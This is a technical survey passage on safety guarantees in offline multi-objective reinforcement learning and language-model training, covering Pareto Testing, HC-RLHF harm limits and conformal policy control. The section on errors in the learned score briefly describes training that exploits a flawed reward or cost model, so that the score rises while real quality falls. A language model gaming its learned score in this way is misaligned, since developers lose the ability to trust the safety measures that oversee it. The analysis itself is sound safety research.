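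The main measure of success is hypervolume, the size of the region that the frontier dominates. In the insulin example, with (0, 0) as the reference point, policies A, B and C together have a hypervolume of 60. A and C alone have 51, and B alone has 42. A frontier with no safe policy can therefore have a higher hypervolume than B, the only policy that is both safe and Pareto-optimal.

Yang and colleagues compared FP2 with MODULI, the previous best method, on 36 datasets, two-thirds of which lacked part of the range of weights. FP2 had a higher hypervolume on 30, with a median gain of about 1 percent. The median gain in how evenly the policies cover the frontier was larger, at 29 percent. Replacing the flow model with a diffusion model gave similar results, so most of the benefit seems to come from the staged training.

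FP2 also adapted quickly. When Yang and colleagues trained it on five tasks and gave it 1,000 training steps on the sixth, its hypervolume was 11 to 63 percent higher than MODULI's under the same conditions. They have not established how much of this gain comes from learning about trade-offs and how much from learning about movement in general. Extra training on missing weights usually helped too, but on one task it lowered the hypervolume from 1.95 to 1.89.

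A frontier lets users see the available trade-offs before they choose one. A patient may not know what weight to put on avoiding lows, but can compare a policy that leads to five lows a month with one that leads to two. The same network can also serve patients with different priorities.

FP2 does not give the probability that the policy a user picks is better than a baseline. The reported scores are averages over three training runs, which show how repeatable the training is. Yang and colleagues could run each policy in a simulator, which a clinic with only patient records cannot do. Their data came from policies trained for about 500 sets of weights per task, whereas a physician's records usually reflect one way of treating patients and contain little information about very different trade-offs.

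Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, trained policies on MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database used in the sepsis experiment. After training, users could choose how to balance survival against a short hospital stay. The table compares the estimated returns of the most successful frontier method and a policy that imitates the clinicians, with all the weight on survival.

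| Evaluation method | Frontier method | Imitation of clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.913 | 0.045 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.529 | 0.529 |

Fitted Q evaluation learns a model of future returns instead of reweighting the records, as importance sampling does. One estimate suggests a very large improvement over the clinicians and the other suggests none. The confidence intervals for the importance-sampling estimates were 0.621 and 0.824 wide. Bansal and Sharma consider the frontier method promising, but these results cannot show whether it is safe.

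### Why an estimated frontier is too optimistic

The winner's curse affects a whole frontier as well as a single best policy. Suppose 20 new policies have the same true values as the baseline, 5 on each of two objectives, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, 3.6 of the 20 will appear Pareto-optimal, and the highest estimate on each objective will average about 6.9. There is a 99.7 percent chance that the estimated frontier will contain at least one policy that appears to beat the baseline on both objectives.

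Adding objectives makes the frontier less selective. With three objectives, about 7.3 of the 20 identical policies would appear Pareto-optimal, because a policy needs only one lucky estimate to avoid being dominated.

Training on the best recorded runs can introduce the winner's curse into the policy, because some of those runs may have done well by luck. On one robot task, the second stage of FP2 used only 264 runs from a dataset of about 50,000. Luck plays little part in these simulated movements, so a good run usually reflects good actions. In patient records, however, some of the best outcomes would come from risky doses that happened to do no harm, and a network trained on those cases could learn to repeat the doses.

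### Optimality and provable improvement

Satija and colleagues see optimality and safety as conflicting aims when the data are fixed. Showing that a policy is Pareto-optimal means ruling out every policy that might dominate it, including those that rely on actions rarely seen in the data. This requires strong assumptions about coverage, such as the concentrability assumption behind the Lagrangian method. An analyst who only wants to show an improvement can just compare one new policy with the baseline.

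Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, prove that improvement is the easier target. They study a single yes-or-no treatment with one outcome and several types of people, and compare how much data an algorithm needs to reliably answer different problems. The algorithm may abstain, but its probability of giving a wrong answer must be at most δ. An improving policy has to beat both treating everyone and treating nobody, but for some types it can keep whichever of these is the default.

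Suppose treatment has an effect of 1 on the first type, −1 on the second and 0.01 on the third. An improving policy can treat the first, leave the second untreated and make no decision about the third. An optimal policy must also make the right decision about the third, which brings almost no benefit. Detecting an effect of 0.01 takes about 10,000 times as many observations as detecting an effect of 1, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

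Determining whether an improving policy exists is at least as easy as finding one. Bastani and colleagues prove that it is strictly easier than finding one with any algorithm that meets a monotonicity condition. A hospital might therefore learn that a better policy exists before it can identify one, and so have good reason to collect more data.

The baseline requirement can exclude trade-offs that people would accept. Policy C lowers the score for glucose control from 5 to 4 but raises the score for avoiding lows from 5 to 9. Many patients would choose it, but the joint requirement with zero slack rules it out. In the sepsis experiment, the constrained weighted sum greatly raised the estimated survival return but failed because its penalty for rare treatments rose slightly. If the survival estimate were reliable, many doctors would probably accept that trade.

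This objection is a good reason to choose the guaranteed objectives and the slack carefully. A slack of 1.5 on both objectives would allow C and still exclude A. But users may not know how much slack they want until they have seen the options. If they set it after looking at the test results, the guarantee no longer holds. They can avoid this by estimating the frontier on one part of the data and testing policies on another.

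### How Pareto Testing works

Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, developed such a method for choosing the settings of a trained model. The user puts limits on some risks, which are average losses, and leaves other objectives free. The method has five steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. On the first part, estimate all the risks and free objectives for each candidate setting, and keep the candidates on the estimated frontier.
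3. Still on the first part, calculate a p-value for each candidate and each limited risk. This bounds the chance of seeing such a low estimate if the true risk were above its limit. Order the candidates by their largest p-value, starting with the smallest.
4. On the second part, recalculate the p-values and test the candidates in that order. A candidate passes if its largest p-value is at most δ. Stop at the first failure.
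5. Among the candidates that passed, choose the one that does best on the free objectives.

For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple p-value:

p = exp( −2n (α − estimated risk)² )

where α is the limit and n the number of test cases, provided the estimated risk is below the limit. With a limit of 5 percent, an estimate of 2 percent and 2,500 cases, p is 0.011. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues use a tighter version.

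Taking the largest p-value applies the intersection-union principle, so δ need not be divided among the risks. It need not be divided among the candidates either, because they are tested in a fixed order and testing stops at the first failure. The method can therefore approve an unsafe candidate only if it approves the first unsafe one in the order, and the probability of this is at most δ, however many candidates follow.

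Here is an invented example with two limited risks and δ at 0.10.

| Order | p-value, risk 1 | p-value, risk 2 | Largest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | Pass |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.15 | Fail, stop |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Not tested |

A Bonferroni correction would test all five candidates at 0.02 and approve none. Ordered testing approves three but misses the fifth, which would have passed if tested. A poor order therefore makes the method less useful without making it less safe. The same is true of an overly optimistic estimate of the frontier, because the first part of the data determines only which candidates to test and in what order.

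With probability at least 1 − δ, all the approved candidates meet all their limits, so the user can compare them and pick any one, or choose among them at random. This keeps the main benefit of a frontier, which is that the user can see the trade-offs and choose between them, but limits the choice to candidates that have passed.

### Experiments and extensions

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues used the method to reduce the computation needed to run BERT, a language model from 2018. Three thresholds controlled how many words it dropped, how early it stopped and how many of its attention components it used, with 6,480 combinations of settings. The risk they limited was the loss of accuracy compared with the full model, and the free objective was the amount of computation.

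Pareto Testing found settings that needed less computation than those found by any other method with a guarantee, on all five text-classification tasks and at every tested limit on accuracy loss. In the detailed comparison on one task, the methods with a guarantee exceeded the limit in fewer than the permitted 10 percent of 100 random splits, while methods that treated the estimates as exact exceeded it in more than 10 percent. Ordering all the combinations by p-value without first finding the frontier led to settings that needed more computation, because many combinations had similar accuracy but needed different amounts of computation.

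They also limited the loss of accuracy on the worst-served class of texts. The limit on average accuracy determined the result when it was strict, but when it was loose, the worst-class limit determined the result instead and average accuracy stayed well within its limit.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, show that testing only one of two risks can leave the other uncontrolled. They tuned a simulated wireless base station that had to keep average delays below 10 milliseconds for one group of devices and 12 milliseconds for another. Over 100 random splits of the data, testing only the first delay led to violations of the second limit 83 percent of the time, and testing only the second led to violations of the first 87 percent of the time, whereas Pareto Testing kept both risks under control.

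Later extensions use prior knowledge or need less data. One replaces the single testing order with a graph of which settings are expected to be more reliable. For example, when choosing instructions for a language model, longer and more detailed instructions are tested first. Farzaneh and Simeone also describe methods that choose which settings to test as results arrive, or that combine a few correct labels with many labels produced by another model.

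### Using the baseline as the limit

Pareto Testing uses fixed limits, but it can enforce the joint requirement if the baseline's returns take their place. For each candidate policy π, the test has to reject the hypothesis that

for some k, J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) ≤ −ζ

The candidate's score is again its largest p-value across the objectives. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that passes meets the requirement on all objectives.

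Ordered testing would also close one of the gaps in MO-HCPI, which is that it tests ten blends on the same data. If MO-HCPI used the training data to order the blends and stopped testing at the first failure, it could test each blend at the full δ.

In the insulin example, suppose the baseline's values are known and the estimates for the new policies equal their true values, with a standard error of 0.5. B's smaller gain is 1 point, on lows, so its largest p-value is 0.023. C and A each fall below the baseline on one objective, so their largest p-values are close to 1. With δ at 0.10 and no slack, B passes, then C fails and testing stops.

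This result also depends on the uncertainty in the baseline's return. If the estimate of that return also has a standard error of 0.5 and comes from separate data, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 and B's p-value rises to 0.079. B still passes at the 0.10 level but would fail at 0.05. If both estimates come from the same records and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.22 and the p-value is below 0.00001.

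An error in the baseline estimate affects every candidate. If the estimate is too low, they all look better than they are. As long as each p-value allows for this error, ordered testing remains valid, because its proof concerns only the first unsafe candidate and does not require independent tests.

The BERT experiment already worked this way, with the full model as the baseline. The full model and a cheaper version classified the same texts, and the loss counted those that only the full model got right. This is stricter than necessary because it ignores the texts that only the cheaper version got right. If only the full model is right on 3 texts in 100, and only the cheaper version is right on 2, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point but the loss is 3 in 100.

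Policies for sequential decisions are harder to test than text classifiers. Engineers can run every version of BERT on the same texts, but a clinic has to rely on off-policy evaluation. The policies at the ends of the frontier usually differ most from the baseline, so their estimates are the noisiest. Policies closer to the baseline are therefore more likely to pass, even if others on the frontier have much larger estimated gains. FP2 policies are also harder to evaluate because training does not directly produce the action probabilities that importance sampling needs.

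### Learning safely from new data

If the program may collect new data, it can explore more of the frontier, but it must also be safe while learning. Li and colleagues propose an algorithm for this setting that uses optimistic estimates of rewards to encourage exploration and pessimistic estimates of costs to stay within fixed limits. With high probability, every policy it runs has expected costs within those limits.

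The result also approaches the best safe trade-off for the user's weights. After T episodes, the remaining gap is at most proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. A second version explores before receiving the weights and can then compute a safe policy for any weights without further exploration.

Both algorithms must start with a policy whose costs are known and strictly below every limit. If the policy is given but its costs are unknown, an extension estimates them conservatively and still avoids violations. If no such policy is given, another extension must first find one, and the total violation during learning is bounded by a constant.

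Under the joint requirement with zero slack, a baseline in use does not qualify as a starting policy, because it lies exactly on every limit and has no margin for exploration. With a positive slack ζ, the baseline has a margin of ζ on each objective, which the program could use to try policies that may be slightly worse.

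## Language models trained under a high-confidence harm limit

A developer can test a new language model without importance weights by having it answer any prompt and scoring the answers, whereas a clinic cannot try new doses on past patients. Scoring is difficult because people have to judge whether an answer is harmful, and developers usually train a second model to imitate those judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* combines such a learned score with the held-out test used in MO-HCPI. The method, HC-RLHF, puts a high-confidence limit on the average harm score of a model's answers.

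Here a prompt is the state, a complete answer is the action and the language model is the policy. Each episode lasts one step.

### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. A single overall choice mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, since a model that refuses every risky question is harmless but often useless. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2023, therefore has people choose both the more helpful and the more harmful answer in each pair. The helpfulness choices train a reward model, and the harmfulness choices train a cost model. HC-RLHF also collects both kinds of choices and trains both models.

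The cost model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score C(x, y), chosen so that

P(people judge y₁ more harmful than y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)))

If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the model predicts that people will call it more harmful 88 percent of the time.

### Choosing and testing a candidate

HC-RLHF starts from a reference model that has already learned to follow instructions, and splits the available prompts into a training set and a held-out set. On the training set it looks for the model with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, subject to

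average cost + K · (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the harm limit. The term with K makes the constraint deliberately pessimistic, to offset the winner's curse from checking thousands of slightly different models against the same prompts. The developers set

K = 4t / √B + 2t / √n

where B is the number of answers in a training batch, n the number of held-out prompts and t the quantile from Student's distribution. They picked the factors 4 and 2 because these balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice.

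The candidate then answers the held-out prompts. If m is the average cost of these answers and s their standard deviation, HC-RLHF returns the candidate only if

m + t · s / √n ≤ τ

Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The printed algorithm compares the left-hand side with zero instead of τ, which would make the test too lenient when τ is negative. Subtracting τ from every cost corrects this.

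The training constraint adds a much larger margin to the average cost than the final test does. With 4,000 held-out prompts and δ at 0.1, the final test adds 0.02 standard deviations. The training constraint adds about 0.5 if B is 128, the number of answers in a full batch, or about 1 if B is 32, the number on each processor. A candidate that satisfies the training constraint will therefore nearly always pass the test.

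### Results

The developers applied HC-RLHF to three small models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B, and compared it with Safe RLHF. Both methods used the same reward and cost models.

An experiment to measure the failure rate ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, each time with 1,000 resampled training examples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. None of the 30 models exceeded the harm limit on a large separate dataset. If the true failure rate were 10 percent, 30 independent runs would all stay within the limit only about 4 percent of the time. But every candidate also passed the held-out test, so the test never had to reject a harmful one. The result is therefore evidence for the pessimistic training constraint, but little evidence of how well the test catches harmful candidates.

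A second experiment used LLaMA3.2-3B with 72,000 training examples and harm limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run. Safe RLHF might have done as well if its limit had included a margin similar to HC-RLHF's.

The cost model rated as safe 97 to 99 percent of the answers from models trained with HC-RLHF. The developers also had GPT-4o-mini compare answers to 100 new prompts.

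| Base model | Criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The gaps in harmlessness are at best weak evidence of a real difference. With ties excluded, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 6 percent of the time for LLaMA and 10 percent for Qwen.

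The gain in helpfulness is clearer but harder to explain. A stricter harm constraint can only shrink the set of permitted models, so it cannot raise the highest achievable reward. The gain must come from another difference in training, such as how close each method got to its optimum.

### What the guarantee covers

With δ at 0.1, at most about 10 percent of runs on fresh data should return a model whose average cost is above τ. The cost is the score from the learned cost model, averaged over prompts from the same distribution as the held-out ones. The t-test's normal approximation is reasonable with 4,000 prompts. HC-RLHF gives no guarantee on helpfulness, because it maximizes helpfulness in training but never tests it.

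A limit on the average harm score can also allow individual answers to be severely harmful. If nine answers score −10 and the tenth scores 80, the average is −1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of the new model's costs with that of the reference model. Its constraint adds up the improvements at every quantile where the new model has a lower cost, and requires a total of at least 10. It does not subtract the quantiles where the new model is worse, so a model can pass even if its highest costs exceed the reference model's. By the cost model's scores, the version that counts only the highest costs gave safe answers 97 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent for the reference model. The method has no held-out test and no confidence level.

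Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, use 5,000 prompts with known safe answers and measure how much the log-probability of each answer drops after further training. The drop may exceed 0.1 for at most 5 percent of the prompts. Because a count is hard to optimize, they replace this requirement with a stricter, smoother constraint. At their settings, it limits the average drop to 0.005, with gains counted as zero so that improvements on easy prompts cannot make up for drops on others. The limit applies to those 5,000 prompts and gives no confidence level for new ones.

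### A fixed limit or the reference model's own score

HC-RLHF uses a fixed harm limit τ chosen by the user, so it does not test whether the new model is at least as safe as the old one. It counts "No Solution Found" as safe by definition, but a developer who gets this result and goes back to the reference model may be using a model that exceeds the limit.

Another weakness of the fixed limit is that the human choices do not determine where zero lies. The cost model learns only from differences in cost between answers to the same prompt, and adding 5 to every cost leaves those differences unchanged. Safe RLHF sets the zero point by adding training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out. In the experiments of Chittepu and colleagues, the reference model's average cost happened to be about zero, so a limit of zero roughly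 meant "no worse than the reference model". With another cost model, the same limit could be much stricter or much looser.

Comparing the two models directly would solve both problems. To require no loss on several objectives, a developer would change the test as follows:

1. Have the candidate and the reference model answer each held-out prompt.
2. For each objective, calculate the difference between the two scores on that prompt.
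3. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the average improvement in each objective, including helpfulness.
4. Adopt the candidate only if every bound is above −ζ. Otherwise keep the reference model.

Any constant added to the cost model's scores cancels in the differences. When there is a single candidate, each bound can use the full δ by the intersection-union principle. If the differences on one objective have a standard deviation of 10, the margin with 4,000 prompts is 0.2 points, so the slack ζ can be small. Each type of harm that the user wants to limit separately would need its own cost model.

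The requirement is much harder to meet if it also applies during training. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every model run during training to meet several fixed harm limits, including the slightly altered models that the algorithm tests to find a direction of improvement. With m limits, each round needs 2m + 1 estimates: the model's distance from each limit, how each distance would change, and how helpfulness would change. The next update depends on all of these estimates, so they must all be accurate at once, and Chen and colleagues divide the failure probability among them.

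One experiment applied the method to Qwen2.5-3B with one harm limit and only eight trainable parameters. None of the resulting models exceeded the limit in training, whereas 43.5 percent of the models from a conventional method did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74, compared with 2.94 under the conventional method. In a small artificial problem with three limits, the method again never exceeded any of them.

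### How conformal policy control limits departure from a safe policy

HC-RLHF either accepts a candidate or rejects it. *Conformal Policy Control* describes a way to use part of a candidate's improvement when the whole candidate would be too risky. It needs a safe policy π_0 whose expected loss is known to be at most α, and an optimized policy π that nobody has tested. The deployed policy is

π_β(a | x) ∝ min( π(a | x), β · π_0(a | x) )

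so β limits how much more likely an action can become relative to the others. In this made-up example, a prompt has three possible answers, which are harmful with probability 0, 0.1 and 0.4.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe policy | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.5% |
| β = 2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 11.7% |
| β = 5 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 17.3% |
| Optimized policy | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 23.0% |

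With a limit of 15 percent, the program could use β = 2 but not β = 5.

In practice, the method has to estimate the chance of harm from the safe policy's records, reweighted by importance sampling. It adds one imaginary record with the largest possible loss to allow for the next, unseen case. It starts with a small β, raises it until the estimate exceeds α, and uses the last β tried before that.

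Without retraining either model, the program can draw an answer from the optimized policy and accept it with probability min(1, β π_0 / π), drawing again after each rejection. With β = 2, it always accepts the first two answers and accepts the third 20 percent of the time.

This sampling may be slow for long answers. If the optimized model gives each of 200 words 1.05 times the probability that the safe model does, the whole answer is about 17,000 times as likely under the optimized model. With β = 10, the program would accept it about once in 1,700 draws.

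### An average guarantee instead of a high-probability one

The guarantee is that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen β depends on any single record. With α at 0.2, B at 1 and ε at 0.05, the expected loss is at most 0.24. The proof uses exact importance weights, which are too expensive to calculate, so the experiments use approximations.

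This expectation averages over calibration datasets as well as prompts. Suppose the limit is 10 percent. If a procedure produces a policy with 5 percent risk from four out of five datasets and one with 30 percent risk from the fifth, it meets the limit on average but exceeds it for 20 percent of datasets. If another procedure produces a policy with 9 percent risk from 95 percent of datasets and one with 60 percent risk from the rest, it satisfies a guarantee that risk stays within the limit with 90 percent probability, but its average risk is 11.6 percent, which is above the limit.

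Like HC-RLHF, conformal policy control uses a fixed limit. Setting α to the safe policy's own risk would leave no margin for the imaginary worst case, so the program would often return the safe policy. The method also controls only one loss. A user concerned about several types of harm could set the loss to 1 whenever an answer causes any of them, which would limit the chance that any occurs but would not set a separate limit for each type.

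The medical question-answering experiment tested a related method for choosing a threshold and did not regulate a language model's policy. The method removed claims with low confidence scores from GPT-3.5's answers to limit the share of false claims among those left. Over 25 random splits, this share was at or below the target on average, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. One alternative with a high-probability guarantee removed more true claims.

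The experiments with policy control itself used smaller problems. In choosing training examples for three regression tasks, policy control kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20 percent target and sometimes made the resulting predictions more accurate. In a test modeled on protein design, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols. Without control, over 80 percent of its proposals were soon infeasible. Limiting the infeasible share to levels above 60 percent gave slightly better final designs than no control, probably because fewer trials were wasted. These limits would be far too loose for harmful answers.

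### Errors in the learned score

If the cost model scores a harmful answer as safe, the held-out test in HC-RLHF does too, because it uses the same cost model. Testing on more prompts makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error. Training can also make the error worse by steering the language model toward answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes this effect for reward models, where the learned reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls.

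An independent evaluator can rank models differently from the cost model. In one comparison by Chittepu and colleagues, the cost model rated 88 percent of their model's answers safe and 93 percent of Safe RLHF's. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated their model better 39.6 percent of the time and Safe RLHF better 31.8 percent. This is weak evidence of an error, because the prompts were different and the results varied widely between training runs, but it is a reason not to judge a model only by the score it was trained on.

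Chen and colleagues avoid a learned score by using human judgments directly, which requires many judgments. Their language-model experiment used 256 simulated judges per question, or about 157 million judgments over 300 rounds. Training with the learned score and having people label only the held-out answers requires fewer judgments. If people find 5 harmful answers among 500, the harm rate is below 1.9 percent with 90 percent confidence, regardless of the cost model's errors. Conformal policy control can also use these labels because it needs only the recorded losses.

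### Prompts that change after deployment

HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Harmful requests that were rare in training may become common, and people may reword them to get around the model's refusals. Suppose the average harm score is −10 on ordinary prompts and 50 on adversarial ones, and the limit is zero. If 5 percent of prompts are adversarial, the average is −7, which is within the limit. If 20 percent are, the same model averages 2 and exceeds it.

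Conformal policy control corrects for the change in answers that the new policy causes, because the program can compute each answer's probability under both policies. It does not correct for changes in the prompts, so *Conformal Policy Control* recommends monitoring for them and recalibrating when they occur.

A developer can also test separately on the prompts that matter most. In the example above, the model would have failed a separate limit for adversarial prompts at the start, however common those prompts were. Separate testing protects against a change in the mix of known types of prompt but not against new types of attack.

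According to Entesari and Fazlyab, further training on a new task can weaken a model's refusals even if the new data are harmless. A test of the original model no longer applies after such training, so the developer has to repeat it.

### Repeated testing on the same prompts

The pessimistic constraint in HC-RLHF accounts for repeated use of the training prompts, but not of the held-out prompts. A developer who gets "No Solution Found" will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt adds to the risk, as with repeated use of MO-HCPI. Pareto Testing's rule of stopping at the first failure does not help a developer who wants to continue.

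With thousands of prompts, correcting for testing several candidates adds little to the margin. Testing each of ten candidates at 0.01 instead of 0.1 raises it from 0.020 to 0.037 standard deviations. The developer has to set the number of attempts in advance or use new prompts each time.

The guarantee in conformal policy control already covers the search over β, but it does not cover calibrating several optimized policies on the same records and deploying the one that looks best.
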